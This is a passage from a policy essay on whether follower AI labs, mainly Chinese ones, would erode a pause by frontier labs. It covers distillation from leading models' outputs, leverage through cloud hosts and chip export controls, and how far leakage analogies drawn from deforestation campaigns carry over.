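Followers learn a lot just from finding out that something works. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs produced their own within months. DeepSeek used perhaps a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is a guess.

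Developers can also train on a leading model's answers, a method often called *distillation*. When researchers trained a smaller Alibaba model on the output of DeepSeek's R1, it scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34%, so the method works much less well for very small models. About four billion tokens (word fragments) of output can be enough for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of it.

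Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. Labs that are behind still need to build their own practice tasks and have their models learn from them by trial and error. Z.ai and MiniMax also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they could simply copy the leading labs' results. Leading labs have also picked up some methods from DeepSeek's papers.

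So the followers would probably slow down in a pause, but not immediately. They could keep copying the leaders' last models until they caught up, and after that they would have to make advances themselves. In the toy example, if followers kept their full pace for the first four months and half of it for the remaining eight, they would finish four months beyond the leaders' stopping point. The delay would be eight months, twice what it would be if they never slowed. Half is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure, and a single breakthrough by a follower could make any estimate wrong.

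The effect on followers also depends on what the leaders stop doing. If a company continues its research but keeps its best model private, or offers it only to chosen customers as Anthropic did with Mythos, followers can't train on its outputs. Campaigners who stop a release may therefore slow followers more than they slow the lab. That would be a poor result for those who want research to halt, but it could be a good one for those worried about dangerous abilities spreading.

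### Reaching developers without a Western brand

Soy farmers had no brands either, and campaigners reached them through traders. AI has similar intermediaries, because few people can run a large open-weight model at home, even though anyone can download one. CAISI rented data-centre chips to test GLM-5.2, and American companies such as Together and Fireworks sell access to Chinese models they host themselves. These hosts, and the cloud companies behind them, could refuse models whose developers publish no safety tests. Business customers could require their suppliers to do the same.

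Hosts lose leverage over a given ability as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a good home computer matched frontier performance within a year. Pressure on hosts could therefore delay wide access to an ability by perhaps a year, and it wouldn't stop a government or criminal group with its own servers. App stores have even less leverage, because they can remove a company's chatbot but not the model's weights.

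Chips are the strongest point of control so far because few companies make them, they are hard to copy, and every developer needs them. Epoch AI expects export controls and the weakness of China's own chip industry to keep Chinese labs from closing the gap over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. But only governments can impose export controls, so they fall outside private politics. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, which would end this leverage.

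It is unclear whether public shaming would work on a Chinese company. Z.ai signed at Seoul when it had few foreign customers to lose, which suggests that it wanted to be seen as a responsible member of the field, but not enough to publish a framework afterward. A stock market listing might help because investors can question the company, though shareholders whose stock has risen ninefold in six months rarely ask difficult questions. For Chinese companies that follow their regulator's lead, campaigners would probably have more influence by pressing the regulator. This gives PauseAI another reason to seek a treaty rather than more company pledges.

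### Where the comparison with crops fails

Some AI harms add up like the damage from soy farming, where one field's soy is much like another's and the total depends on how many fields farmers clear. If one company stops its model from writing scam emails, scammers can switch to another model and do nearly as much harm. Developers outside the campaign who have spare chips can take on extra users quickly, so by the price formula from the first section, leakage would approach 100% at almost any coverage short of complete. One lab's refusal probably does little to prevent misuse of abilities that free models already have.

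Leakage could be quite low for dangers from new abilities, even though it is almost complete for everyday misuse. These dangers may depend on the most advanced system in existence, which no number of older models can match. Only a handful of companies can build such a system, so a campaign needs to win over far fewer firms than the soy and palm oil campaigns did. Other developers can't quickly take their place, because that requires chips, money and years of experience.

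Leakage could still do serious harm, because an outsider's harm may be worse than the harm it replaces, as when logging moves to forests that lose more carbon per log. In the toy example, outsiders hold the lead from the fifth month of the pause. If they publish their weights, nobody will be able to monitor or withdraw the world's most capable model. At present, defenders with access to the best closed models have some months to repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open-weight models. AISI describes this as preparation time. A pause by the leaders alone would use up that time, unless they used the pause to help defenders.

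An outsider that took the lead might not publish its weights, however. Giving a model away makes much more commercial sense for a company that is behind and wants attention than for one that has just taken the lead. Companies have changed their minds about openness before. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, and less than two years later Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has long championed open weights but has kept some of its strongest recent models closed.
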